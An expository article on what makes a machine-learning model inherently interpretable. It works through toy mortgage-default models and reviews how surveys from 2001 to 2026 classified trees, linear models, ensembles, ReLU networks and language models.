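# What counts as an inherently interpretable model, and why the answer keeps changing

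## The models, and what it means to understand one from its structure

A machine-learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. An inherently interpretable model, also called "intrinsically interpretable" or "interpretable by design", is one that people can supposedly understand from its structure, without a separate method to explain it. The label matters most when a prediction affects somebody's liberty, health or money and someone else has to check or defend it. Researchers once used it for small linear models and decision trees, but have since claimed it for deep neural networks and, by 2026, for language models with billions of parameters. Whether those claims are right depends on which of several meanings people give to "understand from its structure".

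### Four models of one loan

Suppose a lender wants to estimate the chance that a borrower will default on a home loan, using two features (input variables): the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021) describes a real case of this kind at the bank Wells Fargo, with a sample of 16,000 mortgages and more features. Score and LTV were the two most important. A higher score lowered the predicted risk, and a higher LTV raised it. The toy models below follow those directions, but their numbers are only illustrative.

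A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results:

risk (%) = 40 − 0.06 × score + 0.2 × LTV

An applicant with a score of 650 and an LTV of 90 gets 40 − 39 + 18 = 19%. Each extra point of LTV adds 0.2 percentage points for every borrower. At extreme values the formula can give an impossible result, such as minus 3% for a score of 850 and an LTV of 40. Logistic regression fixes this by putting the same kind of sum through an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression for its credit models and cites interpretability as a reason.

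A decision tree sorts borrowers into groups through yes-or-no questions. In the toy version, a score of 680 or more gives a risk of 5%. Below 680, the risk is 20% if LTV is above 80 and 11% if it is not. The philosopher Räz (2024) describes the training procedure in *ML interpretability*. It tries every feature and cut-off, keeps the split that leaves the smallest error, and repeats the search within each resulting group. The risk for a group is the average outcome of its past loans, so 20% means that one in five of those borrowers defaulted.

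An additive model, also called a GAM, keeps the sum but replaces each straight line with a curve:

risk (%) = 8 + f₁(score) + f₂(LTV)

Suppose f₁ is 6 at a score of 650 and −2 at 750, while f₂ is zero up to an LTV of 80 and then rises by 0.5 for each additional point of LTV. The model then gives the same applicant 8 + 6 + 5 = 19%. The lender can plot and inspect each curve separately. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which can be shown in a heat map. A model's interaction order is the largest number of features it combines in one inseparable term. The formula above has order one, which rises to two if pairs are included. The toy tree also has order two, because LTV matters only for borrowers who score below 680.

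A ReLU network consists of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and outputs zero otherwise. Two units are enough here:

A = max(0, 700 − score)

B = max(0, (LTV − 80) + 0.1 × (700 − score))

risk (%) = 5 + 0.1 × A + 0.6 × B

For the applicant with a score of 650 and an LTV of 90, A is 50 and B is 15, so the risk is 5 + 5 + 9 = 19%. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) calls the list of which units are on and which are off the activation pattern. All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region, and within a region the network reduces to one linear formula, its local linear model. With both units on, that formula is 69 − 0.16 × score + 0.6 × LTV. The toy network has four regions, each with its own formula. Real networks have many more units, in layers that feed one another.

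| Model | Score 650, LTV 90 | Score 650, LTV 80 | Score 750, LTV 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 19% | 17% | 7% |
| Decision tree | 20% | 11% | 5% |
| Additive | 19% | 14% | 6% |
| ReLU network | 19% | 13% | 5% |

The models give nearly the same prediction for the first applicant but different predictions about how a smaller loan would affect that person. One hopes to learn about this kind of effect from a model's structure.

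A transformer language model takes pieces of text as input, where the loan models take features, and predicts the next piece using many layers that pass information between positions in the text. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* that the standard design mixes a word's identity with its context in one internal vector, the hidden state, which makes it hard to isolate the contribution of a single word sense.

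### Inherent interpretability and post-hoc explanation

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model that a separate method produces after training. LIME, a common method, varies an applicant's data slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP, another common method, assigns each feature a share of the prediction.

Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, it would be equivalent to the model, and the lender wouldn't need the original. If it is wrong for one applicant in ten, nobody knows which applicants those are, so the lender can trust neither the explanation nor the model it explains. Matching the model's outputs is not enough either, because the explanation may use different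 features to reach them. For example, it could correctly report that a network gives higher risk estimates to borrowers with past delinquencies, even though the network never received delinquency as an input.

This argument applies most strongly to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A loan officer who only wants to know what the toy network predicts at an LTV of 80 can run it and get an exact answer, 13%. Molnar (2025), in the textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, likewise writes that what-if plots and counterfactuals faithfully reflect a model's raw predictions, whereas LIME and SHAP are closer to further models on top of the first.

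The ReLU network shows how hard it can be to separate intrinsic from post-hoc interpretability. If LIME varies the applicant's data only within one activation region, it recovers the coefficients −0.16 and 0.6. If its variations cross into neighbouring regions, it returns a blend of several formulas, and the network doesn't apply that blend to any applicant. The local linear model avoids this error because it follows exactly from the weights, but extracting it still requires running a procedure on the trained network. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, who wrote a software toolkit to do this, nevertheless class the result as intrinsic interpretability.

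Gao and colleagues define intrinsic methods by causal necessity, meaning that the parts people interpret are used in the computation, so changing them changes the output. The linear model meets this criterion because raising its 0.2 to 0.3 changes every prediction, whereas changing a coefficient in LIME's formula has no effect on the network. The local linear models are harder to classify. The toy network does not store −0.16 anywhere; the number is the sum of what passes through A and what passes through B, and adjusting either weight also changes the formula in another region.

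Even old and simple models can blur the distinction between inherent interpretability and post-hoc explanation. Molnar observes that people usually convert the coefficients of a logistic regression into odds ratios before reading them, which is already a step after training. Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many trees, count as opaque, but if each tree is limited to a single split, the result is close to an additive model. In a linear model, a feature's effect for one applicant minus its average effect is exactly its Shapley value, the quantity that SHAP computes. If the average LTV is 75, the applicant at 90 has a Shapley value for LTV of 0.2 × 15, or 3 percentage points. According to *MonoQPM* (2026), which modifies an interpretable model after training, architectures designed to be interpretable often need further post-hoc analysis to be understood thoroughly.

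### One borrower or all of them

Local interpretability means understanding one prediction and its surroundings, while global interpretability means understanding the model's behaviour over all inputs. In a linear model, local understanding gives global understanding, because anyone who learns how a point of LTV changes one borrower's risk knows how it changes everyone's. Räz notes that trees do not permit this inference. The 5% in one group of the toy tree can't be inferred from the 20% in another, so a person has to start from the whole partition and work down. Averages are a poor substitute, since the average effect of LTV in that tree is positive even though LTV has no effect for borrowers who score 680 or more.

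Sudjianto and Zhang rated several model types for local and global interpretability, from one star to four. Generalized linear models, the family that includes linear and logistic regression, got four stars on both. Decision trees and sparse ReLU networks, in which training pushes many weights to zero, each got four stars locally and two and a half globally. The ratings are Sudjianto and Zhang's own judgement, based on a checklist of properties such as additivity and smoothness, and were not tested in an experiment with readers. The equal scores for trees and sparse ReLU networks are awkward for anyone who counts trees as interpretable and neural networks as opaque.

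### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Lipton split the idea of transparency, of understanding how a model works, into three.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. All four loan models, including the neural network, meet this standard, as the arithmetic above shows. Size can mean either the size of the whole model or the number of steps in one prediction. A full tree ten questions deep has 1,024 final groups, far too many to survey, but any one applicant passes through only ten questions.

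A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The 0.2 in the linear model means that risk rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point of LTV. Unit B in the network, which adds the LTV above 80 to a tenth of the shortfall in credit score, is harder to explain intuitively, and we can't expect to explain every unit in a network with thousands of them.

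Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training arrives at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee. A lender could have this kind of transparency and still know nothing about the formula that training produced.

As a model grows, it can remain interpretable in one sense but not in another. If the linear model has 1,000 features, each with a plain meaning, every coefficient is as easy to read as before, and the training guarantee still holds. But at ten seconds for each multiplication and addition, one applicant takes nearly three hours, and no one can keep the whole formula in mind; Rudin cites a limit of seven items, give or take two. The model is decomposable but not simulatable by a person. A model can also be simulatable but not decomposable. A formula with two inputs is quick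 to work through, but if each input is an unnamed mixture of 300 bank transactions, its coefficients have no plain meaning. Lipton concluded that neither linear models nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable as a class, since a big enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The later journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first fix a specific definition.

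Lipton also warned that coefficients are fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune deficiency. Räz accepts the point but says it concerns a different question, whether the model is right about the world. A person can fully understand what a formula computes without learning anything true about why people default.

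Räz is also less pessimistic about the concept itself. On his account, interpretability comes in degrees, and it falls as a model gets larger, takes more inputs, has more complicated curves for single features, or has more interactions between features. These factors trade off against each other. A small tree can combine three features at once and still be easy to grasp, because it only applies three tests in a row, so a cap on interaction order would exclude some models that people can easily understand. There is therefore no single scale on which to set a threshold, though one can still say clearly what a person understands about a given model.

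### Creel's three kinds of transparency

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel (2020) distinguished three kinds of transparency in scientific computing, where the thing to be understood is a running program as well as a formula. Functional transparency is knowledge of the whole algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. A loan officer who knows the tree's two questions and three risk figures has it. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm, such as where it stores the cut-offs and how it handles a score of exactly 680. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. For example, if the credit bureau's file has a blank score and the software reads it as zero, the applicant is placed in a high-risk group, and nobody could tell that this had happened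 from the algorithm or the code alone.

Creel holds that a person can have any of these without the others. Someone who traces every unit's response to an input in a small neural network has some structural knowledge, but lacks functional knowledge if they still don't know how much each unit contributed to the result or why the network succeeds. LIME provides the opposite, because it outlines the rule behind one decision but gives no information about the parts that carried it out.

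This also bears on simulatability. Stepping from one input to one output shows a single path, and Creel objects that a program could pass that test through its simplest path, such as one that immediately ends in an error message. Understanding the program requires knowing how its parts relate, because that knowledge also covers inputs nobody has tried. For models, structural transparency means knowing how the parts and their connections produce the output. This takes hardly more work than tracing one applicant through the toy tree's two questions, but in a large network it takes far more than tracing one input.

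### What can move the boundary

With this many senses in play, the set of models that count as inherently interpretable can change for three different reasons.

One way to get an interpretable language model is to build a new one. The Backpack language model, which Gao and colleagues include in their survey, gives every word several fixed vectors, one for each sense, and predicts from a weighted sum of these vectors. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) assumes that ordinary training optimises only prediction and creates no variables that both explain the output and drive it, so an interpretable language model needs a different kind of training.

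A new criterion can change which models count as inherently interpretable, even when the models themselves have not changed. One example is the checklist behind the star ratings. Another is *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025), which treats a model as a graph and counts it as inherently explainable if valid explanations cover every part and every required combination of parts. A criterion precise enough to apply to any model is a membership test, a procedure for deciding whether the model counts as inherently interpretable.

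The answer can also change when someone finds new evidence about an old model. ReLU networks were in wide use well before Sudjianto and colleagues published a method for writing a trained one out as an exact set of linear formulas. The method changed neither the networks nor the belief that people can read a linear formula. New evidence can count against a model too, for instance if people turn out to misread coefficients that everyone assumed they understood.

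## The written record: which models have been called interpretable, 2001 to 2026

Surveys, textbooks and taxonomies record which models researchers called interpretable, and why. Linear models and decision trees appear on almost every list from 2001 on. Neural networks were at first the standard example of an opaque model, but by 2026 a survey of interpretable designs could consist mostly of them. Some changes to the lists came from new models, others from new criteria or new evidence about old models.

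### The usual list

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave models letter grades. A single decision tree got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which combines the votes of 50 or 100 trees grown on altered versions of the data, got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because it is so hard to trace how that many trees produced the result. Breiman called linear regression "fairly interpretable" and neural networks less so. He did not define interpretability and used the word as a synonym for simplicity.

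Breiman's evidence for the tree's A+ was an anecdote. In a study of delays in criminal trials, he showed a large tree to some Colorado judges. One split separated out District N, where cases took longer, and as the judges left, one told another that this confirmed an old suspicion about the people there. The anecdote suggests that the judge understood that split, but not that anyone understood the whole tree.

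Breiman also cautioned that removing a random 2 or 3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error. Linear models have the same problem. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may predict about equally well but imply that different variables matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. The A+ therefore describes how easily people can read one tree, and an equally accurate tree might have suggested a different explanation.

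Later lists of interpretable models kept Breiman's favourites. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti and colleagues, 2018) found that researchers recognised a small set of interpretable models: decision trees, rules and linear models. In the preface to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019), a widely used textbook, Molnar gave the same three as examples of "simple, interpretable models". His chapter on such models also covered logistic regression and additive models.

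Guidotti and colleagues, like Breiman, judged interpretability by ease of understanding, which the works they reviewed usually approximated by size. Size meant the number of nonzero coefficients in a linear model, the depth of a tree, or the number of conditions in a rule. But a model's size depends on how it is written. The toy loan tree has two splits. The same predictions can be written as three rules with five conditions in total: one rule for scores of 680 or more, one for lower scores with an LTV above 80, and one for lower scores with an LTV of 80 or less. Guidotti and colleagues accepted that judging which version is more complex can be very subjective.

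The order of the rules matters too, because in an ordered list the third rule applies only if the first two do not, so it can't be understood on its own. One can instead count the conditions a typical case passes through, but Guidotti and colleagues thought this measured the explanation of a prediction more than the model.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2019) extended the list to six families. Besides linear and logistic regression, trees, rules and additive models, it included k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, and Bayesian models, which use a network of probabilities to represent how variables depend on each other. None of these methods was new, but the list had grown because the criterion had become more detailed. The added detail came from a paper that had questioned whether the old list made sense.

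### Lipton's challenge to the list

Lipton complained in 2016 that papers assumed without argument that certain models were interpretable. Under the three senses of transparency, a big linear model or a deep tree can fail to qualify as transparent when a compact neural network does. Lipton used this to argue against the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks.

Lipton argued that a deep network can often work from raw or lightly processed data, such as a patient's measurements over time, while a linear model usually needs hand-engineered features to predict as well. These features can be hard to understand, so the lender may have a simple coefficient attached to an obscure variable. Lipton pointed to a study of medical records in which linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Users therefore often have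 to choose between an understandable training procedure and understandable inputs.

This does not make deep networks transparent, because readable inputs are only one part of decomposability. Lipton accepted that linear models are more algorithmically transparent and have a better record in the study of nature, though he knew of no theoretical reason why they must. But the argument means that the name of a model family is not proof of interpretability.

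Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adopted Lipton's three senses of transparency and largely kept the list of models he had criticized. They ranked the senses so that a simulatable model, at the highest level, also counts as decomposable and algorithmically transparent. As a tree or linear model grows, it drops first to decomposable and then to algorithmically transparent, but never below that level.

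This ladder has two problems. First, a model can reach a higher level without meeting the one below it. The formula with two unnamed mixtures of bank transactions is easy to work through, but its parts have no plain meaning. Second, the bottom level is very easy to reach. A linear model reaches it even when its variables and interactions are too complex to analyse without mathematical tools. According to the paper's table, such a model still needs no post-hoc explanation, although according to the text, linear models may need visual aids when the audience is not expert.

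Multi-layer neural networks, tree ensembles (models that combine many trees) and support vector machines (which separate classes with a boundary in a space of transformed features) failed all three levels, whatever their size. This would exclude the toy loan network, whose whole calculation fits on three lines, but not a linear model with 1,000 features. Size therefore affected a model's grade only if the model belonged to one of the favoured families. Although Lipton had changed the criterion, the models that counted as interpretable were almost the same as before.

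Some authors became stricter about models that were already called interpretable. Rudin wrote that standard procedures for growing trees, including the one Breiman had helped to develop, choose splits one at a time and so tend to give inaccurate or uninterpretable results. Such a procedure might use 200 conditions where five would predict as well. Rudin considered a tree interpretable if the training procedure kept it small, for example by penalizing each extra leaf. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, the procedure adds a leaf only if doing so reduces training error by at least one percentage point.

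Molnar also grew more careful. He keeps the old models on his list, but in *Methods Overview*, from the 2025 edition, he applies the term "entirely interpretable", "if at all", only to the simplest models, such as very sparse linear regressions or very short trees. He distinguishes these from models with interpretable parts and from models with interpretable predictions. A regression with hundreds of features has interpretable parts, because one can still read each coefficient. A method that classifies a picture by finding the most similar pictures has interpretable predictions, because one can look at the matches.

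### How neural networks joined the list

The first step away from a single definition came in 2019, when Rudin argued that interpretability depends on the domain. An interpretable model usually has a form constrained to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. Sparsity is often a good constraint for tables of meaningful features, such as loan data, but it makes no sense for photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would hardly be easier to understand.

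Rudin's examples therefore differ by type of data. For criminal records, she gives a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and prior offences. For medicine, she gives scoring systems, a kind of sparse linear model that adds up small whole-number points. For images, she gives prototype networks, which compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training images and add up the weighted similarities. A prototype network might identify a sparrow because its head, throat and feathers each resemble those of known sparrows.

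The comparisons determine the network's answer, so they explain it faithfully, which many post-hoc explanations don't. But they don't make the whole network readable, because the prototype layer sits at the end of a deep network that learns its own measure of similarity. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched two heads and how much the match counted, but not why it scored them as similar. Calling this network interpretable required both a new kind of model and a looser criterion, since it would have failed under Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' levels of transparency.

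Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, wrote the approach as a general training problem:

minimise: average prediction error + C × interpretability penalty

subject to: an interpretability constraint

In a loan model, the penalty might count the features, and the constraint might require that predicted risk never fall as the loan-to-value ratio rises. C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. Choosing a tree or a particular neural architecture also counts as a constraint.

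Rudin and colleagues' guide to suitable models includes trees and rule lists, scoring systems, additive models and case-based reasoning, which covers prototype networks. For images, text and other raw data, it adds disentangled neural networks, whose designers try to make different parts represent different concepts. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and generally prefer fully interpretable models for tabular data.

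They also think a complete list of interpretability measures would be futile, just as a complete list of accuracy measures would be. The comparison is only partly convincing. Once someone picks one of the many accuracy measures, two people with the same model and test data get the same number. With "more easily understood by humans", they have nothing to compute until they agree on a task, an audience and a threshold. The definition suits designers, who can choose a constraint for each project, but it doesn't give anyone judging a finished model a way to decide whether it counts as interpretable.

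### The star template of 2021

Sudjianto and Zhang offered something more specific for tabular data, a template with eight rows plus a spare one for anything else the assessor wants to add.

| Characteristic | What makes a model easier to interpret |
|---|---|
| Additivity | The prediction is a sum of separate feature effects |
| Sparsity | There are few features or components |
| Linearity | The effects are straight lines or constants |
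| Smoothness | The effects are continuous, without jumps |
| Monotonicity | An effect runs in one direction where experts expect it to |
| Visualizability | People can plot the effects |
| Projection | If the model blends features into new ones, each blend uses few features and overlaps little with the others |
| Segmentation | If the model divides the data into groups, there are few of them |

The assessor fills in each row twice, once for local and once for global interpretability. Four stars mean that the model satisfies the constraint automatically, three that a designer can easily impose it, two that a designer can impose it roughly, and one that the model cannot satisfy it. Projection and segmentation do not apply to models that don't use them. A final row gives the overall rating, but the template has no formula for combining the others. Sudjianto and Zhang's overall ratings were these:

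| Model | Local stars | Global stars |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | 4 | 4 |
| Additive model | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| GAMI-Net | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| ExNN | 3 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 4 | 2.5 |
| SIMTree | 4 | 2.5 |
| Sparse ReLU network | 4 | 2.5 |

GAMI-Net is an additive model that uses small neural networks to fit curves for single features and pairs of features. ExNN first combines features and then fits a curve for each combination. SIMTree is a decision tree with a small model of the same kind as ExNN in each final group, where an ordinary tree has a constant.

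Trees and sparse ReLU networks score equally because of how the template treats segmentation. It counts a ReLU network's activation regions as groups, like the final groups of a tree, and both models are easy to read within a group and harder to read across groups. New evidence made this comparison possible, as Sudjianto and colleagues had extracted exact linear formulas from trained networks. The template also changed the criterion by breaking interpretability into properties that a network and a tree can share, whereas earlier lists had mostly given each model family one verdict.

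The comparison leaves out how a person finds the right group. In the toy tree, the loan officer answers at most two yes-or-no questions. In the toy network, the officer has to calculate whether (LTV − 80) + 0.1 × (700 − score) is above zero to know whether unit B switches on. With 20 features and several layers, nobody could tell at a glance which formula applies to an application. The assessor can penalise this in the projection row, but the overall scores were still equal.

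The stars also rate what a family allows, which can differ from what a particular model does. Three stars in the sparsity row mean that someone could easily make the model sparse. A generalized linear model with 1,000 features belongs to a four-star family even if nobody has removed any of them. The ratings are a sensible guide for designers choosing where to start, but a bank's model validator assessing a finished model would need to apply the rows again to that model.

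### Tree ensembles get a second chance

Breiman gave random forests a failing grade for interpretability, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues wrote that combining trees removes every kind of transparency. Sudjianto and Zhang listed tree ensembles among the models known for lacking transparency. In his 2025 edition, Molnar still writes that boosted trees do not normally count as interpretable, but his list of models that are interpretable by design now includes one kind of boosted tree model, proposed by Yang and colleagues in 2024.

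Their method limits the depth of boosted trees, rewrites the trained ensemble as single-feature effects and interactions, and prunes some of those effects. Molnar describes this as a mixture of interpretability by design and post-hoc interpretability. The depth limit and the pruning change the model, while the rewriting changes only what a person has to read and keeps the predictions the same. Breiman objected that nobody could follow a vote among 100 trees. That objection is much weaker if a few curves and heat maps give the same predictions, but it still applies to Breiman's forests, which had no such limit on depth.

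The 2025 list also includes prototype-based neural networks for images. The textbook therefore covers more models than it did in 2019, and its criterion has shifted from simplicity to constraint. Molnar now says that a training algorithm produces interpretable models if it restricts its search to them. That describes where the interpretability comes from but leaves open which models count as interpretable.

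### Language models in 2026

By April 2026, Gao and colleagues had sorted interpretable designs for language models into five groups. The first makes each operation readable and includes additive models and networks built from curves that can be plotted. The second passes predictions through named concepts, usually with a concept bottleneck. The third separates a model's internal representation into parts with different meanings, as the Backpack model does with word senses. The fourth divides work among modules, mainly in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The fifth encourages sparsity, for example by forcing most of a transformer's weights to zero.

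Most of these are new models, but the criterion for calling a model interpretable has changed too. Breiman's judges had to be able to follow a tree, whereas Gao and colleagues' test of causal necessity requires only that changing a part changes the output. A typical weight in an ordinary neural network would also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that a part is interpretable. Once we agree that there is an interpretation, we can use the test to check whether it is built into the model.

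In a mixture-of-experts model, the router's choices affect the output, and anyone can record which experts it selected. But Gao and colleagues note that designers usually tune the routing to spread work evenly, not to give each expert a clear subject. A log might show that a sentence went to experts 12 and 47, but not what those experts do. The survey therefore concentrates on variants whose designers simplified the experts, made them much more specialised, or tied the routing to tasks or language families.

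The survey draws some of its other boundaries generously. It includes gated layers, which let a network turn internal signals up or down for each input, even though they do not enforce strict sparsity and many ordinary language models already use them. It also counts hybrid concept bottlenecks as intrinsic, although they let some information bypass the named concepts. A reader could therefore inspect every concept and still miss part of the reason for a prediction. Gao and colleagues describe this as giving up some fidelity for better performance.

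According to the survey, the field has no widely accepted definition or measure of intrinsic interpretability, and sparsity does not guarantee that a feature has a clear meaning. Most of the designs had been tested only at small or moderate scale. The survey is therefore good evidence that researchers now try to build interpretable language models, but much weaker evidence that the large ones are as readable as a small decision tree.

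### Attention weights: a claim in retreat

Attention is the clearest case of movement in the other direction. An attention layer assigns a weight to each position in a text and uses the weights to combine information across positions. Researchers often coloured the words by weight and presented the result as showing what the model had relied on. The weights looked like a built-in explanation because they came from inside the model.

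In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this idea on recurrent networks, which read a text in sequence, for tasks such as text classification and question answering. The attention weights often agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed the word. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights for the same text that left the prediction nearly unchanged, which makes it hard to treat either set of weights as the reason for the prediction.

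In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text while keeping the rest of the trained model fixed, which did not show that any model would learn such weights. They therefore trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention. This worked to some degree, but the resulting weights were less helpful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model, so the original attention had apparently captured something real about the task. On some datasets, however, equal weights for every word performed about as well as learned ones, so attention could explain little there.

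They also disputed Jain and Wallace's standard of proof. The existence of several accounts of the same prediction is a problem for someone who wants the one true account, but not for someone who wants a plausible one. Neither paper shows that attention weights are useless, but together they make it unsafe to assume that a heat map of weights is a faithful explanation without testing the model in question.

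Ordinary attention has not regained its place on the later list by Gao and colleagues, who give it no category of its own. They do include the Backpack model, which applies attention-like weights to its word senses. Each weight shows how much a particular sense contributed to the output, but not how the model computed that weight for that sentence.

### Who does the rating

In the table, a dash means that the source gives no clear verdict on the family. Star ratings show the local score first.

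| Source | Linear models | Single trees | Additive models | Tree ensembles | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breiman, 2001 | Fairly | A+ | — | F | Less than linear |
| Lipton, 2016 | Not as a class | Not as a class | — | — | Depends on the sense |
| Guidotti and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | Yes | — | — | Usually hard |
| Rudin, 2019 | If sparse | If sparse | Yes | — | Prototype networks |
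| Molnar, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | — |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rudin and colleagues, 2021 | If sparse | If sparse | Yes | — | Prototype, disentangled |
| Sudjianto and Zhang, 2021 | 4 / 4 | 4 / 2.5 | 3.5 / 3.5 | Opaque | Sparse ReLU: 4 / 2.5 |
| Molnar, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | If constrained | Prototype networks |
| Gao and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | — | Yes | — | Five groups of designs |

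Several of these authors rated their own models. Sudjianto, Zhang and their co-authors developed GAMI-Net, ExNN and SIMTree, as well as the toolkit for reading ReLU networks. They did not give their own models better scores than the classical ones, but they chose which models to include as well as how many stars each received. Rudin's main examples also include work by Rudin and close collaborators. Self-ratings are not always favorable. Breiman gave his own random forests an F for interpretability, while calling them the method of choice for prediction. But people who rate their own models may know them far better than future users will.

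The agreement on trees and linear models across ten rows is also less impressive than it looks, because Guidotti and colleagues reported what earlier papers recognised, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues built on Lipton's categories. A model family can stay on the list for 25 years because each survey cites the one before it. Guidotti and colleagues found that none of the works they reviewed had run a real experiment on how long people need to understand an explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined explainability relative to an audience, but their table gives each model family the same rating for a statistician as for a borrower.

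## Proofs that one kind of model equals another

Sparse ReLU networks got the same star ratings as decision trees because of a theorem, which holds no matter who does the rating. Researchers have proved that a ReLU network equals a set of linear formulas and also a kind of decision tree, and that boosted trees of limited depth equal additive models. In each case, a model that people called opaque computes the same function as one they called interpretable. Whether both models should therefore have the same label is a separate question.

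### Why a ReLU network is a set of linear formulas

A ReLU unit in effect multiplies its weighted sum by 1 when the unit is on and by 0 when it is off. For a whole layer, one can write these ones and zeros along the diagonal of a matrix D and fill the rest of the matrix with zeros. A network with input x and two hidden layers then computes:

h₁ = D₁(W₀x + b₀)

h₂ = D₂(W₁h₁ + b₁)

output = W₂h₂ + b₂

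The W matrices hold the weights, the b terms are constants, and D₁ and D₂ record the activation pattern. Putting the first line into the second, and the second into the third, gives:

output = W₂D₂W₁D₁W₀ x + (W₂D₂W₁D₁b₀ + W₂D₂b₁ + b₂)

All inputs in one activation region share the same D₁ and D₂, so everything on the right except x is fixed. The product in front of x is the local linear model's row of coefficients, and the bracket is its constant. Each further layer adds another W and another D, so the argument works at any depth. If the network estimates a probability, the formula gives the value that goes into the final S-shaped curve.

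Each region is convex, meaning that if two borrowers are in the same region, so is every borrower on the straight line between them. A first-layer unit is on when a weighted sum of the features is positive, so its boundary is a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two features. Once we know which first-layer units are on, the sums in the second layer are also linear in the features, so their boundaries are straight within that part of the input space. A region is what remains after all these straight cuts, which is why it is convex.

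Chu, Hu and colleagues proved this in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018), two years before Sudjianto and colleagues published their toolkit. The 2018 proof covers any unit whose response consists of straight pieces. Chu and colleagues called a model interpretable if it explicitly gives its decision features, the coefficients that separate one class from another, as a formula. Their definition does not limit the number of formulas.

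### A network with six units

Sudjianto and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two inputs between −1 and 1, two units in the first layer and four in the second:

a = max(0, (x₂ − x₁)/√2)

b = max(0, (x₁ + x₂)/√2)

c = max(0, a + b/4 − 0.3)

d = max(0, a/2 + b/3 − 0.3)

e = max(0, a/3 + b/2 − 0.3)

f = max(0, a/4 + b − 0.3)

They use the example only to show the regions, so it needs an output. The simplest choice is to add up the last four units: output = c + d + e + f. Running two inputs through the network gives these values:

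| Unit | x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.8 | x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.424 | off |
| b | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| c | 0.301 | off |
| d | 0.148 | off |
| e | 0.195 | 0.054 |
| f | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| Output | 1.157 | 0.461 |

For the input (0.2, 0.8), all six units are on. Across the second layer, the weights on a add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 25/12, and so do the weights on b. The constants add up to −1.2, so the output is 25/12 × (a + b) − 1.2. x₁ cancels in a + b, leaving √2 × x₂, so the local linear model is 2.946 × x₂ − 1.2. At x₂ = 0.8 it gives 1.157, the same as the forward pass.

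For the input (0.8, 0.2), only b, e and f are on. The weights on b add up to 1.5 and the constants to −0.6, so the formula is 1.061 × (x₁ + x₂) − 0.6. This gives 0.461, which again matches.

So x₁ has no effect near the first input and as much effect as x₂ near the second. If x₂ stays at 0.8, changing x₁ between about −0.77 and 0.77 has no effect. Just above that range, unit c switches off and the coefficient of x₁ jumps to 0.53. The inputs (0.76, 0.8) and (0.77, 0.8) get almost the same outputs, 1.157 and 1.158, but different explanations. Chu and colleagues wanted similar inputs to get similar explanations, but the theorem guarantees this only within a region.

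The zero coefficient also hides two opposing effects inside the network. Raising x₁ lowers the output through unit a at a rate of 1.473 and raises it through unit b at the same rate. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proposes separate linear formulas for chosen paths through the network, whereas the local linear model combines all the active units. In the paper's example, one path explains why the network leans towards the positive class and another explains the opposite. The local linear model gives the correct net effect, but someone who wants to know how the parts produce the output also needs the paths.

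Units a and b divide the square of possible inputs into four parts. Where both are on, the boundaries of the four second-layer units cut the part into 11 regions. In each of the two parts where only one is on, the boundaries are parallel and make five strips. Where both are off, the second layer receives only zeros, so there is one region. The total is 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22.

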